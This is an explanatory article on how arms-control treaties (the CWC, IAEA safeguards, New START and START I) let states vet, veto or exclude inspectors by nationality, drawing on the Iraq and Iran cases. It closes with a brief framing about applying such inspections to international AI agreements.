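# Inspector vetting, nationality vetoes and escort rules in arms inspections, and how they would apply to AI

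## What is an on-site inspection, and what secrets does it put at risk?

An on-site inspection is a visit by outsiders to a facility, such as a missile base, chemical plant or nuclear reactor, under an agreement that lets them check whether the inspected state is keeping its promises there. States that limit their weapons by treaty also monitor each other with satellites and intercepted signals, which can be enough for something as large as a missile silo. Checking weapons that are small, mobile or under a roof usually requires a visit.

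Inspectors may work for a rival government, and the building they enter may hold secrets unrelated to the treaty. Arms control agreements therefore let the inspected state reject particular inspectors, have its own officials accompany the others, and restrict what they carry, photograph and write down. Researchers are now asking whether inspections under such rules could also verify an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI).

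### From notice to report

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the treaty that bans chemical weapons, sets out an unusually full timetable for a visit. Its inspectors belong to the Technical Secretariat, the staff of an organisation that the treaty created. The general rules in the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* require the organisation's head, the Director-General, to first send the inspected state a notice with the type of inspection, the site, the point of entry, the expected time of arrival and the name of every inspector. The state has one hour to acknowledge it. At this stage the state mainly stands to lose time, because it has to lock away or cover anything secret but lawful at the site before the team enters.

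Officials at the point of entry may examine the team's equipment to confirm that it is the approved kind, because an altered instrument could record far more than the inspection requires. They must then help the team reach the site within 12 hours of its arrival in the country. The facility's staff brief the team for up to three hours, using maps. These maps help inspectors find storage tanks, for example, but would also help anyone planning to bomb the plant or break into it.

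The visit itself puts the most secrets at risk. Inspectors have a right to unimpeded access to the site and choose which items to examine, although the CWC lets the host negotiate what they see in sensitive places, which is known as managed access. They may read records they consider relevant, interview employees in the presence of the host's officials, and ask for photographs and samples. An inspector who is a spy could use an interview to meet a potential source. Records on a declared chemical may be in the same file as details of a company's costs and customers. A sample can reveal a commercial formula as well as a trace of nerve agent, and if the team sends it off-site for analysis, at least two laboratories will handle it.

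Within 24 hours of finishing, the team goes over its preliminary findings with its hosts and gives them a list of the samples, copies and other material it is taking away. The final report is due within ten days, may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and stays confidential. These rules don't cover what inspectors remember or what they have already sent to their headquarters, with which they may communicate in code throughout their stay.

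American and Russian nuclear inspectors followed much the same sequence. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) inspected Russian bases and escorted Russian inspectors around American ones. In its slides, *New START Inspection & Escort 101*, Russian inspectors land and then name the site they want to see. At the end, the chiefs of the two teams sign the report together.

### Why a visit reveals more than compliance

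*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls the underlying problem the transparency–security trade-off. An agreement must let one side see enough to be convinced that the other is complying. But the same access can reveal where a base is weak or how good the inspected state's other weapons are, and if it reveals too much, that state is safer with no agreement.

Their model has two states. A does the monitoring, and B is tempted to arm in secret. In each period an attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. B will not cheat in secret as long as

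δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here S is the largest reward A can offer for compliance, which B forfeits once its attempt is discovered. W is what B can expect after arming successfully, V is what it can expect if A punishes it, and δ discounts the future. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. λ appears on the left because, in the model, a successful attempt becomes known at once. Better detection raises the left side, so deterring B from cheating requires a minimum τ, which rises with the temptation to cheat.

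There is also a maximum level of openness, because as B opens further, A learns more that would help it in a war or an arms race, until A would do better to use that knowledge than to honour the deal. An agreement that relies on inspections can exist only if the minimum does not exceed the maximum. Surprisingly, if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, a workable deal would always exist, however great the temptation to cheat, because B could keep opening up until cheating was no longer worthwhile. So in the model, fear of cheating blocks arms control only when inspections also reveal other secrets.

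How much a visit exposes depends largely on what Coe and Vaynman call "colocated" secrets, which a state keeps in the same place as the thing it has agreed to limit. They compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on making that material into bombs. To check the production ban, inspectors would visit a fairly small number of large reactors and processing plants. To check the ban on bomb-making, they would have to enter many military bases, because a state can do that work quickly and on a small scale, and can pass it off as ordinary explosives testing.

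In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, weapons inspections risked exposing how Saddam Hussein protected himself. The security office that concealed his weapons programmes also guarded him, so inspectors who examined the concealment would learn about his guards. The United States was then helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed visits, nearly always at sites where inspectors could learn about his security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

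Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003, which is a lot to attribute to one cause. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that Iraq blocked inspectors where its ruler's safety was at stake, because captured recordings of Saddam's meetings include his officials discussing that danger. The case also shows a limit of the model, which assumes that both sides know how much a visit reveals, since the US government largely did not know.

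Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for what became the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, then decided it could not accept such visits at its own sites. The final treaty gave inspectors narrower access. American planners also devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving a plant was of the forbidden type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

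The Soviet leadership concluded that its military objected to inspection more to cover up incompetence than to protect Soviet strength. This is awkward for any host that pleads secrecy, because outsiders can't easily tell a state guarding a real secret from one hiding waste or a violation. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect the same difficulty with AI. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover it, and they call the trade-off between verification and secrecy the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

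### Who employs the inspectors

Coe and Vaynman doubt that states can solve this problem by giving a neutral monitor full access and having it report only whether the inspected state complied. One state may fear that the monitor is biased and will withhold evidence of cheating. Another may fear that a rival will infiltrate the monitor's staff, as the United States reportedly did with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq. Much therefore depends on who employs the inspectors.

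*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) distinguishes three models of inspection. In party-on-party inspection, the states in the agreement inspect each other. An agreement-established inspectorate is a new body that the treaty creates. In delegated inspection, the parties give the job to an existing organisation.

Their figures come from a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre of Uppsala University, which covers 99 verification mechanisms in agreements from 1959 to 2015. Using the same data, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, found that 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements were party-on-party. Of the 38 in multilateral agreements, 53% were party-on-party too, while a treaty's own body carried out 26% and an outside organisation 21%. The bilateral figure is less telling than it looks, because two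 states that can inspect each other have little need of a secretariat. And the unit is the mechanism, so a treaty with a dozen procedures counts a dozen times and one that inspectors used every week counts no more than one they never used. (The two teams do not even agree on how many treaties the data cover, 31 or 33.)

Two other patterns in the data are more directly relevant to secrets. Institutional inspectors tended to get access to whole areas, whereas states inspecting each other looked closely at particular items. This is roughly what one would expect if states are warier of letting a rival move around a site than an international official. Institutions also ran 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, but only 21% of mechanisms overall. Challenge inspections are short-notice visits to a site where another state suspects a violation.

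New START was a treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other. It took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The inspections were meant to confirm the data that the two sides exchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). They stopped well before the treaty ended. The two governments paused them in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia blocked their return in August 2022. In January 2023 the United States found that Russia was not complying with the treaty, and a month later President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024) says the announcement only confirmed existing Russian policy.

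New START expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it. That month, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the limits, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that no dialogue was under way. China has little reason to join, because it has just over 600 warheads while the other two have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'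 from unprecedented summit*, 2026) and laid out no steps towards limits on arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

The CWC, by contrast, is in force and has its own inspectorate. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, enforces it with about 100 international civil servants, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who note that the 1997 procedures still largely apply in 2026.

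The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is an example of delegation. In 1968, states agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and gave the agency the job of checking that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. These checks, known as safeguards, are carried out on a far larger scale than chemical inspections, with some 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities.

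### Diplomatic immunity

Once inspectors have landed, the host has little legal power over them. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives them many of the protections of a diplomat under the Vienna Convention of 1961. The host may not arrest or search them, enter their living quarters without consent, read their papers or prosecute them. Their immunity for official work lasts after they go home. Their samples and approved equipment are also inviolable, apart from the check at the border. Inspectors under START I, the 1991 forerunner of New START, had similar immunities, according to the copy of its inspection protocol kept by the Federation of American Scientists.

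Without immunity, a host could confiscate a team's notes or jail an inspector who had found something inconvenient. But immunity also protects an inspector who is a spy. CWC inspectors must respect local law and stay out of the country's internal affairs. If the inspected state believes an inspector has abused these privileges, the treaty provides for consultations with the Director-General to establish whether the abuse occurred and to prevent another. Only the Director-General can waive an inspector's immunity from the host's courts, and only where immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the treaty's implementation.

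Even a successful prosecution would come too late to protect some secrets, such as the layout of a control room, because the inspector would still remember them. The host has a better chance of protecting them earlier, when it can still refuse an inspector at designation, the step by which a named person becomes an accepted inspector for that state.

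## How can a state reject a named inspector?

Designation starts when the inspecting side sends the state a list of names, well before any visit. The state can reject people when it receives the list, and it can later withdraw its acceptance of an inspector, which is known as de-designation. Much depends on seemingly clerical details, such as what happens if the state doesn't reply.

### Chemical weapons inspectors

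Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Technical Secretariat had 30 days from the treaty's entry into force to send every member state a list of proposed inspectors and inspection assistants, with their names, nationalities, ranks, qualifications and experience. A state must acknowledge the list immediately and then has 30 days to refuse anyone on it. It must refuse in writing but need not give a reason. Anyone it has not refused by the deadline counts as accepted.

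The 30 days start when the state acknowledges the list, not when the Secretariat sends it. The treaty requires the state to acknowledge the list "immediately" but sets no deadline in days, so a government could gain a little time by confirming receipt slowly. Once it has confirmed receipt, the inspector is accepted unless it objects within the 30 days.

A refused inspector may not take part in verification anywhere under the refusing state's jurisdiction or control, including its sites abroad. The Secretariat proposes replacements as necessary. When one member state has a facility on another's territory, either government can refuse an inspector through the same procedure. If the facility is in a country that never joined the treaty, the state that owns it must do everything necessary to get the local government to admit the inspectors.

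A state may also object to an inspector it has already accepted, at any time and again without giving a reason. But the objection takes effect only 30 days after the Secretariat receives it, and a state that has received notice of an inspection may not ask for the removal of anyone named on the team. The second rule matters because the notice is short. According to the American *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the treaty, it can be as little as 72 hours before the team arrives for a first inspection of a chemical weapons storage, destruction or production site, and 24 hours for later ones. Without this rule, a state with something to hide could wait for the names and remove the one specialist likely to recognise it. The 30-day delay guards against the same tactic by a state that has only guessed that an inspection is coming.

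States must accept enough inspectors for the Secretariat to have people available and to rotate them, but the treaty sets no number. If the Director-General believes that refusals have left too few inspectors or are otherwise hampering the work, he or she must refer the matter to the Executive Council, a body of member states that oversees the organisation. The designation rules do not specify what the Council may then do, and the refusals stand in the meantime. The OPCW has only about 100 inspectors, so a state would not have to refuse many to leave the Secretariat short, especially of rare specialists.

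These rules also apply to challenge inspections, unless the treaty has a special rule for them. Under the American interpretation in the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the special rule prevails wherever it differs from the general one, even if the two can be reconciled.

### Nuclear inspectors

The IAEA's procedure is more than thirty years older. The agency first set it out in *The Agency's Inspectors* (1960), and its Board of Governors, made up of selected member states, put it into effect in June 1961. Under *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), the Director General sends a state a proposed inspector's name, nationality and grade in writing, certifies the person's qualifications, and discusses the proposal further if the state wishes. The state has 30 days to answer, and the person can become an inspector there only if it accepts. These model clauses bound a state only once it had signed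 an agreement containing them.

Under the same 1961 decision, the Director General could appoint inspectors only after the Board had approved their applications. Governments therefore vet an IAEA inspector twice, first together on the Board and then separately, when each decides whether to admit that person.

After the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agency wrote a new model agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, INFCIRC/153, which is reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Paragraph 9 requires the agency to obtain the state's consent to each inspector. The state may object when it receives the proposal or at any later time, and the agency must then propose somebody else. Paragraph 85 keeps the 30-day deadline but attaches no consequence to missing it. The inspector isn't designated until the state replies,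 so a state can keep someone out by not answering.

The Director General can refer a state to the Board for "repeated refusal" that would impede inspections, but a government that fails to reply could argue that it has refused nobody. The Board need not accept that argument, and the agreement also gives it stronger powers. It can call on a state to take an essential and urgent step without delay, even while the two sides are in dispute. If it finds that the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, it can report the state to the United Nations Security Council. The state cannot contest that finding through arbitration, although either side can take other disputes to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. On paper, the IAEA can therefore respond to obstruction more forcefully than the rules on chemical inspectors provide for, but it can do little about a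 single refusal.

De-designation is also faster under INFCIRC/153 than under the chemical treaty, because INFCIRC/153 has no 30-day wait and no rule against objecting to inspectors after the state learns they are on a team. The agency gives between 24 hours and a week's notice of most routine inspections, and the notice includes the inspectors' names. On a literal reading, a state could object to one of them before the team arrived. The agency may carry out some routine inspections unannounced, which gives the state no chance to object beforehand, but it can send only inspectors the state has already accepted.

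INFCIRC/153 makes it harder to stall at the start. When an agreement takes effect, the two sides should, if possible, settle within 30 days who will check the state's first report on its nuclear material. If they cannot, inspectors are designated temporarily for that job. The clause leaves open whether the state must also consent to these temporary inspectors.

The Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives the agency wider access in states that adopt it, reverses the default. Under Article 11, the Director General informs the state that the Board has approved an inspector, and the inspector counts as designated unless the state rejects them within three months. The agency's letter counts as received seven days after it is sent by registered mail, so a state can't gain time by acknowledging it late. States that adopt the protocol can no longer block an inspector by not replying,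 but they have three times as long to decide. They can still refuse without giving a reason, and can still ask the Director General to withdraw a designation later.

### New START inspectors

Under New START, each government drew up a list of up to 300 inspectors, all its own citizens. The two governments exchanged their first lists within 25 days of the treaty entering into force. Each could then change its list no more than once every 45 days, adding at most 30 names each time. The other side agreed to or objected to each name.

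It could object to a proposed inspector on only three grounds:

- the person was under indictment for a crime on its territory, or had a criminal conviction;
- it had expelled the person;
- it had earlier had the person taken off the list for breaking the rules on inspections.

The aircrew who flew the inspectors in had no such protection, and the host could refuse any of them it found unacceptable. This did little to hinder the inspecting side because the crew stayed behind when the inspectors left for the site, the treaty did not cap the number of crew on the list, and the inspectors could take a commercial flight instead.

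An American or Russian host could also remove an inspector it had already accepted, but only on grounds listed in the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*. The host had to find that the person was under indictment, had previously been convicted or expelled, or had violated the conditions for inspections. The inspecting side then had to strike the person off the list and promptly recall him or her if already in the country, even in the middle of a visit. This is harsher than the chemical treaty, under which a host must accept a team once it has been told about it.

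The last of those grounds was the easiest to abuse, because the host decided whether a violation had occurred. Another procedure in the annex may have discouraged such abuse. Escorts who saw an inspector break a rule could raise it with the team leader, and if the two sides could not settle it on the spot, both could put their accounts in the inspection report. A host that removed an inspector over conduct its escorts had never raised would have had no such record to support its decision.

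New START took most of this from START I, whose *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* allowed 400 inspectors on each list and changes every 21 days. The host had 20 days to answer for each name and had to give a reason only when it objected to someone already on the list. Unlike New START, START I did not include a past breach among the grounds for refusing a proposed inspector, so the inspecting side could apparently propose someone again right after having to recall them.

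START I also let each side list up to 300 monitors, a category that New START dropped. Monitors lived at certain facilities of the other side and continuously watched what came out. The host could refuse a proposed monitor simply by calling the person "unacceptable". Once the host had agreed to a monitor, the grounds for recall were the same as for inspectors.

### Visas

A host with no ground for refusing an inspector could still try to keep that person out by withholding a visa, so all these agreements require the host to issue one. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must provide multiple-entry visas, valid for at least two years, within 30 days of acknowledging the list of inspectors. New START allowed 25 days for exchanging the first lists and another 30 for issuing visas, so the visas were due by day 55, in time for inspections to begin on day 60.

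INFCIRC/153 calls for visas "as quickly as possible" but sets no deadline, so a slow consulate can hold up an inspector whom the government has officially accepted. The Additional Protocol instead gives the state one month from the agency's request to issue the visa. The visa must last at least a year, and the state must renew it for as long as the inspector is designated.

### The rules compared

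| | CWC | New START | IAEA, INFCIRC/153 | IAEA, Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the state does not answer | The inspector counts as accepted | No default; the host owed an answer on each name | The inspector is not accepted | The inspector counts as accepted |
| Time to answer | 30 days from acknowledging the list | In time for visas, due 30 days after the first lists (START I: 20 days) | 30 days from receiving the proposal | Three months from notification |
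| Grounds needed | None | Indictment or conviction, expulsion, or an earlier breach; none for aircrew | None | None |
| Removing someone already accepted | At any time, but only after 30 days | At any time on similar grounds, with prompt recall | At any time, with no waiting period | At any time, with no waiting period |
| Once the host has the team's names | It may not remove anyone | It may still use the recall rule | No special protection | No special protection |
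| Remedy for too many refusals | Referral to the Executive Council | Talks between the two governments | Referral to the Board, with arbitration for some disputes | As under INFCIRC/153 |
| Visas | Within 30 days, valid for two years | Within 30 days of the first lists | As quickly as possible | Within one month, valid for one year |

In the table, the chemical treaty appears to give the host broad grounds for rejecting an inspector but strict limits on when it can do so. This makes sense for an inspection body that can replace people, because a refusal months ahead does little harm, while letting a state remove members from a team that is about to leave would do a great deal.

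### Why the rivals limited the veto

None of these agreements states the reason for its choice of grounds, so any explanation has to be inferred from how the rules fit together. New START's inspectors all worked for the rival government, and a host had to assume that they would report anything useful they noticed. If suspicion had been a valid ground for refusal, a host could have refused all 300 inspectors on the other side's list. Replacing them at 30 names every 45 days would have taken ten rounds and at least 405 days. No higher authority could rule that a government had refused too many inspectors, so the treaty could limit refusals only by limiting the grounds for them.

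An international body can tolerate a free veto more easily. Its inspectors come from many countries and are supposed to serve none of them, so if a state suspects one of secretly working for a government, the objection applies only to that inspector, and the organisation can send another. If the state keeps refusing inspectors, a council of other governments can take notice.

The United States and Russia provide a fair test of this explanation because they accepted both arrangements within eighteen months. Washington and Moscow signed START I, which restricts the veto, in July 1991, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which leaves it unrestricted, in January 1993. Their relations had not improved enough in that time to account for the difference. The two treaties differed in who employed the inspectors and who could review a refusal, as the explanation predicts.

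START I's monitors don't fit this explanation, however. They too worked for the rival government, their list was capped at 300, the inspecting side could add only 25 names every 21 days, and no outside body could review a refusal. By the same reasoning, the host should have needed grounds to reject a monitor, but it could do so without any.

Perhaps the negotiators gave the host more freedom to reject monitors because monitors lived beside a sensitive site, where a spy would have had far longer to watch and to meet people than on a short inspection. The limits on recall would then have protected the monitors already in place. This is plausible, but it is a second explanation, needed only because the first does not fit the monitors. Their case at least shows that rivals do not always restrict the veto. It seems safer to conclude that the two governments restricted it where they most feared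 obstruction, and left it unrestricted where they feared espionage more or, as with aircrew, where a refusal did little harm.

In multilateral inspections, a free veto is tolerable only if the IAEA Board or the OPCW Executive Council acts when a state overuses it. But the prospect of review did not stop Iran from refusing IAEA inspectors or Syria from keeping out a chemical weapons expert.

### An expert under suspicion

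To see the differences, suppose a state's security service believes a foreign missile engineer once reported to an intelligence agency. Its evidence is an intercepted message that it doesn't want to reveal. No prosecutor has charged her, the state has never expelled her, and she has never broken an inspection rule.

Under New START, a host state generally had to accept the inspectors on the other side's list and give them visas, even if it was suspicious of one of them. It could reject an inspector it had indicted, but that required a crime committed on its territory and might have meant revealing evidence it preferred to keep secret. It could also reject an inspector it had expelled years earlier as a diplomat, and a state can expel a diplomat without explaining why. If neither ground applied, the host had to rely on its escorts and wait for the inspector to break a rule. It could, however,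 turn away a member of the aircrew at once.

Now suppose she has retrained as a chemical weapons inspector. The host can refuse her within 30 days of acknowledging the list, without disclosing the intercepted message. If it becomes suspicious only after accepting her, it can still object, but her designation continues for 30 days after the Secretariat receives the objection. An objection received on 1 March would end her designation on 31 March. If the Secretariat announces an inspection on 10 March and names her on the team, the host must let her in and can protect itself only through how it manages the visit.

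Under INFCIRC/153, a state can reject an inspector the IAEA proposes by letting 30 days pass without replying, which leaves her undesignated. Where the Additional Protocol is in force, the state must reject her within three months, but if it misses that deadline it can ask for her removal the next day. A single refusal would hardly impede inspections, so the Director General would have no case to bring to the Board.

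Both organisations let the state protect its source, which is an advantage when the suspicion is sound. But the engineer may be innocent and cannot answer an accusation the state has not disclosed, and the organisation cannot tell whether the state refused her because of an intercepted message, her competence or her nationality.

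## Can a state refuse inspectors because of their nationality?

Most agreements allow a state to refuse inspectors because of their nationality, although few say so. A treaty may explicitly require or bar certain nationalities. More often, a state uses its right to refuse individuals without giving a reason to reject each inspector from a country it distrusts. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes this easy because the list of proposed inspectors gives each person's nationality.

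If a treaty's text bars inspectors of certain nationalities, both sides have agreed to the bar and the inspecting side can plan around it. A state can also exclude a nationality by vetoing its inspectors one by one, which is harder to challenge because the state never has to admit that it has a ban. If five of the OPCW's roughly 100 inspectors came from the excluded country, the Director-General would struggle to persuade the Executive Council that losing them hampered the work.

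### Rules that name a nationality

New START required each side's inspectors to be its own citizens, so a host could hardly object that an inspector was American or Russian. The rule also stopped the United States from sending a British specialist, or Russia from sending a Belarusian one. The treaty does not explain this choice, but the rule meant that each host dealt with only one foreign government, which answered for its inspectors' conduct, and that no third country saw the bases.

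By contrast, the CWC bars nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from challenge inspection teams (*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). The Protocol to the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, has the same rule. The CWC's general rules on designating inspectors contain no such bar.

Excluding the accuser's nationals protects the host from inspectors who might want to prove their government right or collect other secrets. The accuser benefits from excluding the host's nationals, because an inspector with family in the host country may be afraid to report what he finds.

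Neither exclusion covers allies. If the accuser shares intelligence with a dozen allies, citizens of all twelve may serve on the team. The host cannot remove inspectors once it has been told who is coming, so to keep these people out, it would have had to reject inspectors from the allies of every possible accuser long before anyone accused it.

### The accuser's observer

An accusing state that cannot have a national on the team can still ask to send one observer, either its own citizen or a third country's, to watch the inspection without taking part. The observer can attend only if the accused state agrees. Under the CWC, the accused state should accept the observer "as a rule", and the final report must record any refusal.

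The host has little time to vet the observer, because the accuser names them in the inspection request, which may arrive only 12 hours before the team lands. The request form also has a place for the observer's nationality, as an OPCW decision shows. Observers have the same immunities as inspectors, except that the treaty does not make samples or equipment they carry inviolable.

At the site, the observer may go only where the host allows. He or she can make recommendations, which the team follows as far as it sees fit. The host has much less control over information. Throughout the visit, the team must keep the observer informed of its findings, and the observer may communicate with his or her embassy using equipment the host must supply. So an observer who is never allowed inside can still learn what the inspectors found there and report it the same day.

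This partly undoes the protection that the nationality rule gives a host with lawful secrets. The host can easily refuse the observer under the law, but an innocent state that does so will look as if it has something to hide. A guilty state may not much mind having the refusal mentioned in the report. The test ban treaty has nearly the same arrangement. It gives the accused state 12 hours to answer after the treaty's executive council approves the inspection, and allows up to three observers if several states made the request together. Canada's law implementing that treaty, published by Justice Canada, includes the veto by defining an observer as someone "who has been accepted by Canada".

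### The clause in the 2015 Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States, to limit its nuclear programme. Under the agreement's first annex, Iran would also increase its list of approved IAEA inspectors to between 130 and 150 people within nine months of the deal's implementation, which began on 16 January 2016. Only some of them would be in Iran at any one time. Iran would "generally allow" inspectors from nations that had diplomatic relations with it, consistent with its own laws.

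The clause names no country, but it was understood to exclude inspectors from the United States, which had broken off relations with Iran in 1980, and Canada, which had done so in 2012. Abbas Araghchi, one of Iran's negotiators, said that month that American and Canadian inspectors could not come. Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, also said that no Americans would be on the teams.

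The clause probably limited Iran more than it limited the IAEA, though American critics of the deal disliked it. Iran's safeguards agreement already let it reject any inspector without giving a reason. Under the deal, Iran promised to accept a much longer list of inspectors and not to exclude whole nationalities if their governments had relations with Tehran. In exchange, the United States gave up places that Iran could have denied to American citizens anyway. The word "generally" in the clause still left Iran free to refuse a particular French or German inspector.

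The bargain did not last. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying its extra monitoring measures in February 2021. In 2023, Iran rejected several experienced inspectors who reportedly came from countries with embassies in Tehran.

### What Iran has said about Americans since 2025

On 28 May 2025, during talks on a new agreement, Iran's nuclear chief Mohammad Eslami described a looser test than diplomatic relations, based on whether a country had been hostile to Iran. "We have always tried not to accept inspectors from those countries", he said, according to Iran Daily's *Iran may allow US inspectors of IAEA if deal reached*. He said Iran would reconsider accepting Americans through the IAEA if the talks produced a deal that met its demands. The National's *Iran might allow US nuclear inspectors if deal reached* (2025) reports that he called excluding inspectors from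 hostile countries "normal".

Eslami was talking about Americans on the IAEA's staff. Iran was offering to relax its objection to American inspectors only if they worked for the agency. Earlier that month, according to Rudaw, advisers to Iran's foreign ministry had dismissed reports that American inspectors might come outside the IAEA's framework. An American employed by the agency would work under its confidentiality rules and report to its headquarters in Vienna, whereas an inspector sent by the US government would report to a government that was threatening to bomb the sites.

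In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the sites. The question of American inspectors arose again a year later, when Washington and Tehran signed an interim deal to end a war. The US envoy Steve Witkoff told American officials in a private briefing that a letter between Iran and the IAEA would let the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, bring US inspectors with him. The Jerusalem Post's *Tehran to allow nuclear inspections by UN, US officials, Steve Witkoff says* attributes this account to two unnamed sources cited by the Associated Press. The next day Iran's foreign ministry dismissed reports that it would invite the IAEA at all, according to *Iran rules out IAEA inspections of war-damaged nuclear sites* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet.

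Grossi then said his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under the interim deal, while an Iranian diplomat insisted that any visit would have to wait for a final deal (Associated Press, *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating*, 2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, added in a post that the other side would first have to act to end all sanctions (WNYC, *U.N. nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran*).

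By November nationality mattered little, because Iran was keeping all the agency's inspectors out of the bombed sites. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while Iran faced military threats. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported on 19 November that Iran had not let the agency into the bombed sites since the strikes, and that the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Ten days later, according to Press TV's *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026), Eslami ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack while the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes.

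### Nationality in American law

States not accused of having a secret weapons programme also refuse inspectors because of their nationality. The US law implementing the additional protocol, passed in December 2006, bars nationals of any country on the State Department's list of sponsors of terrorism from entering the United States to inspect under the protocol or a related safeguards agreement. Iran has been on that list since 1984. The ban is automatic, so it would exclude a physicist who left Iran as a child and has opposed its government ever since, if she is still an Iranian citizen.

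The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 gives the president more discretion. When he decides whether to object to an inspector, he must give "great weight" to a reasonable belief that the person has belonged to a group involved in terrorism, has done something that would be a felony under American law, or would pose a risk to national security or the country's "economic well-being". No court may review the objection. The act does not list nationality as a ground, but the risk criterion is broad enough for a president to reject one inspector after another from a rival country.

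The Senate had considered going further when it debated the convention in April 1997. The draft resolution of ratification contained a condition that would have required the president to reject all inspectors from certain countries, including sponsors of terrorism. The Senate removed the condition. A blanket ban would have given those countries, and others, an easy excuse to exclude American inspectors.

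The US nationality ban on IAEA inspectors does little harm to the agency's work. The United States is a recognised nuclear-weapon state that accepts safeguards voluntarily, and nobody relies on the IAEA to find out whether it has nuclear weapons. The same ban would do far more damage in a country under investigation. Still, because the ban is written into US law, it is awkward for Washington to argue that Iran may not judge IAEA staff by their nationality.

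### Iraq orders the Americans out, 1997

Iraq tried to ban inspectors by nationality, although it had no right to refuse inspectors. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had been dismantling Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes since 1991 under terms that the Security Council imposed after the Gulf War.

On 23 October 1997 the Council threatened to restrict the travel of Iraqi officials who obstructed inspections. Five of its fifteen members abstained, including Russia, France and China, and Iraq may have concluded that the Council was too divided to act. On 29 October the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, wrote that Iraq would no longer deal with Americans working for UNSCOM. He gave those in the country a week to leave and demanded an end to flights by the American U-2 spy plane that the commission used. According to press reports at the time, about ten of the roughly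 40 inspectors in Iraq were American.

UNSCOM's head, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, refused to choose teams to suit Iraq. He sent out teams that included Americans, and Iraq turned them back. Butler also reported that Iraq had moved equipment out of view of the commission's cameras. Iraq postponed the expulsions while three UN envoys held talks in Baghdad, but the talks ended without a settlement.

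On 12 November the Council, this time unanimously, condemned Iraq and imposed the travel ban. The next day Iraq ordered the remaining Americans to leave immediately, and six of them went by road to Jordan. Butler withdrew most of the other inspectors. On 20 November, after Russia promised to work to lift sanctions, Iraq agreed to take everyone back. The inspectors, including the Americans, returned on 21 November and resumed work the next day.

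Iraq failed to change the composition of the teams, but it disrupted inspections for more than three weeks and obtained a promise from Russia. Iraq repeated the complaint in January 1998, when it blocked a team led by the American Scott Ritter, saying that too many of its members were American or British.

Butler's decision to pull out the other inspectors is the most useful part of the episode for anyone designing an inspectorate. If he had carried on with the remaining three-quarters of his staff, Iraq would have got its ban on Americans with almost no consequences, and could have tried to exclude the British next. By withdrawing, he made Iraq choose between accepting Americans and having no inspections, and the Council would not tolerate an end to inspections. The tactic depended on the Council's backing, and it would not work against a host that was happy to see the inspectors go. It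 was also harder to defend in this case because American intelligence really had used UNSCOM.

### Is nationality a good reason to refuse someone?

The best argument for nationality limits is that a government can put pressure on its own citizens. IAEA and OPCW staff promise to take no instructions from any government, and most no doubt mean it, but an inspector's home state can still prosecute her, withdraw her passport or threaten her parents. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The pressure can also be milder. The OPCW generally limits its staff to seven years, so a chemist who hopes to return to a government laboratory has reason to stay on good terms with that government.

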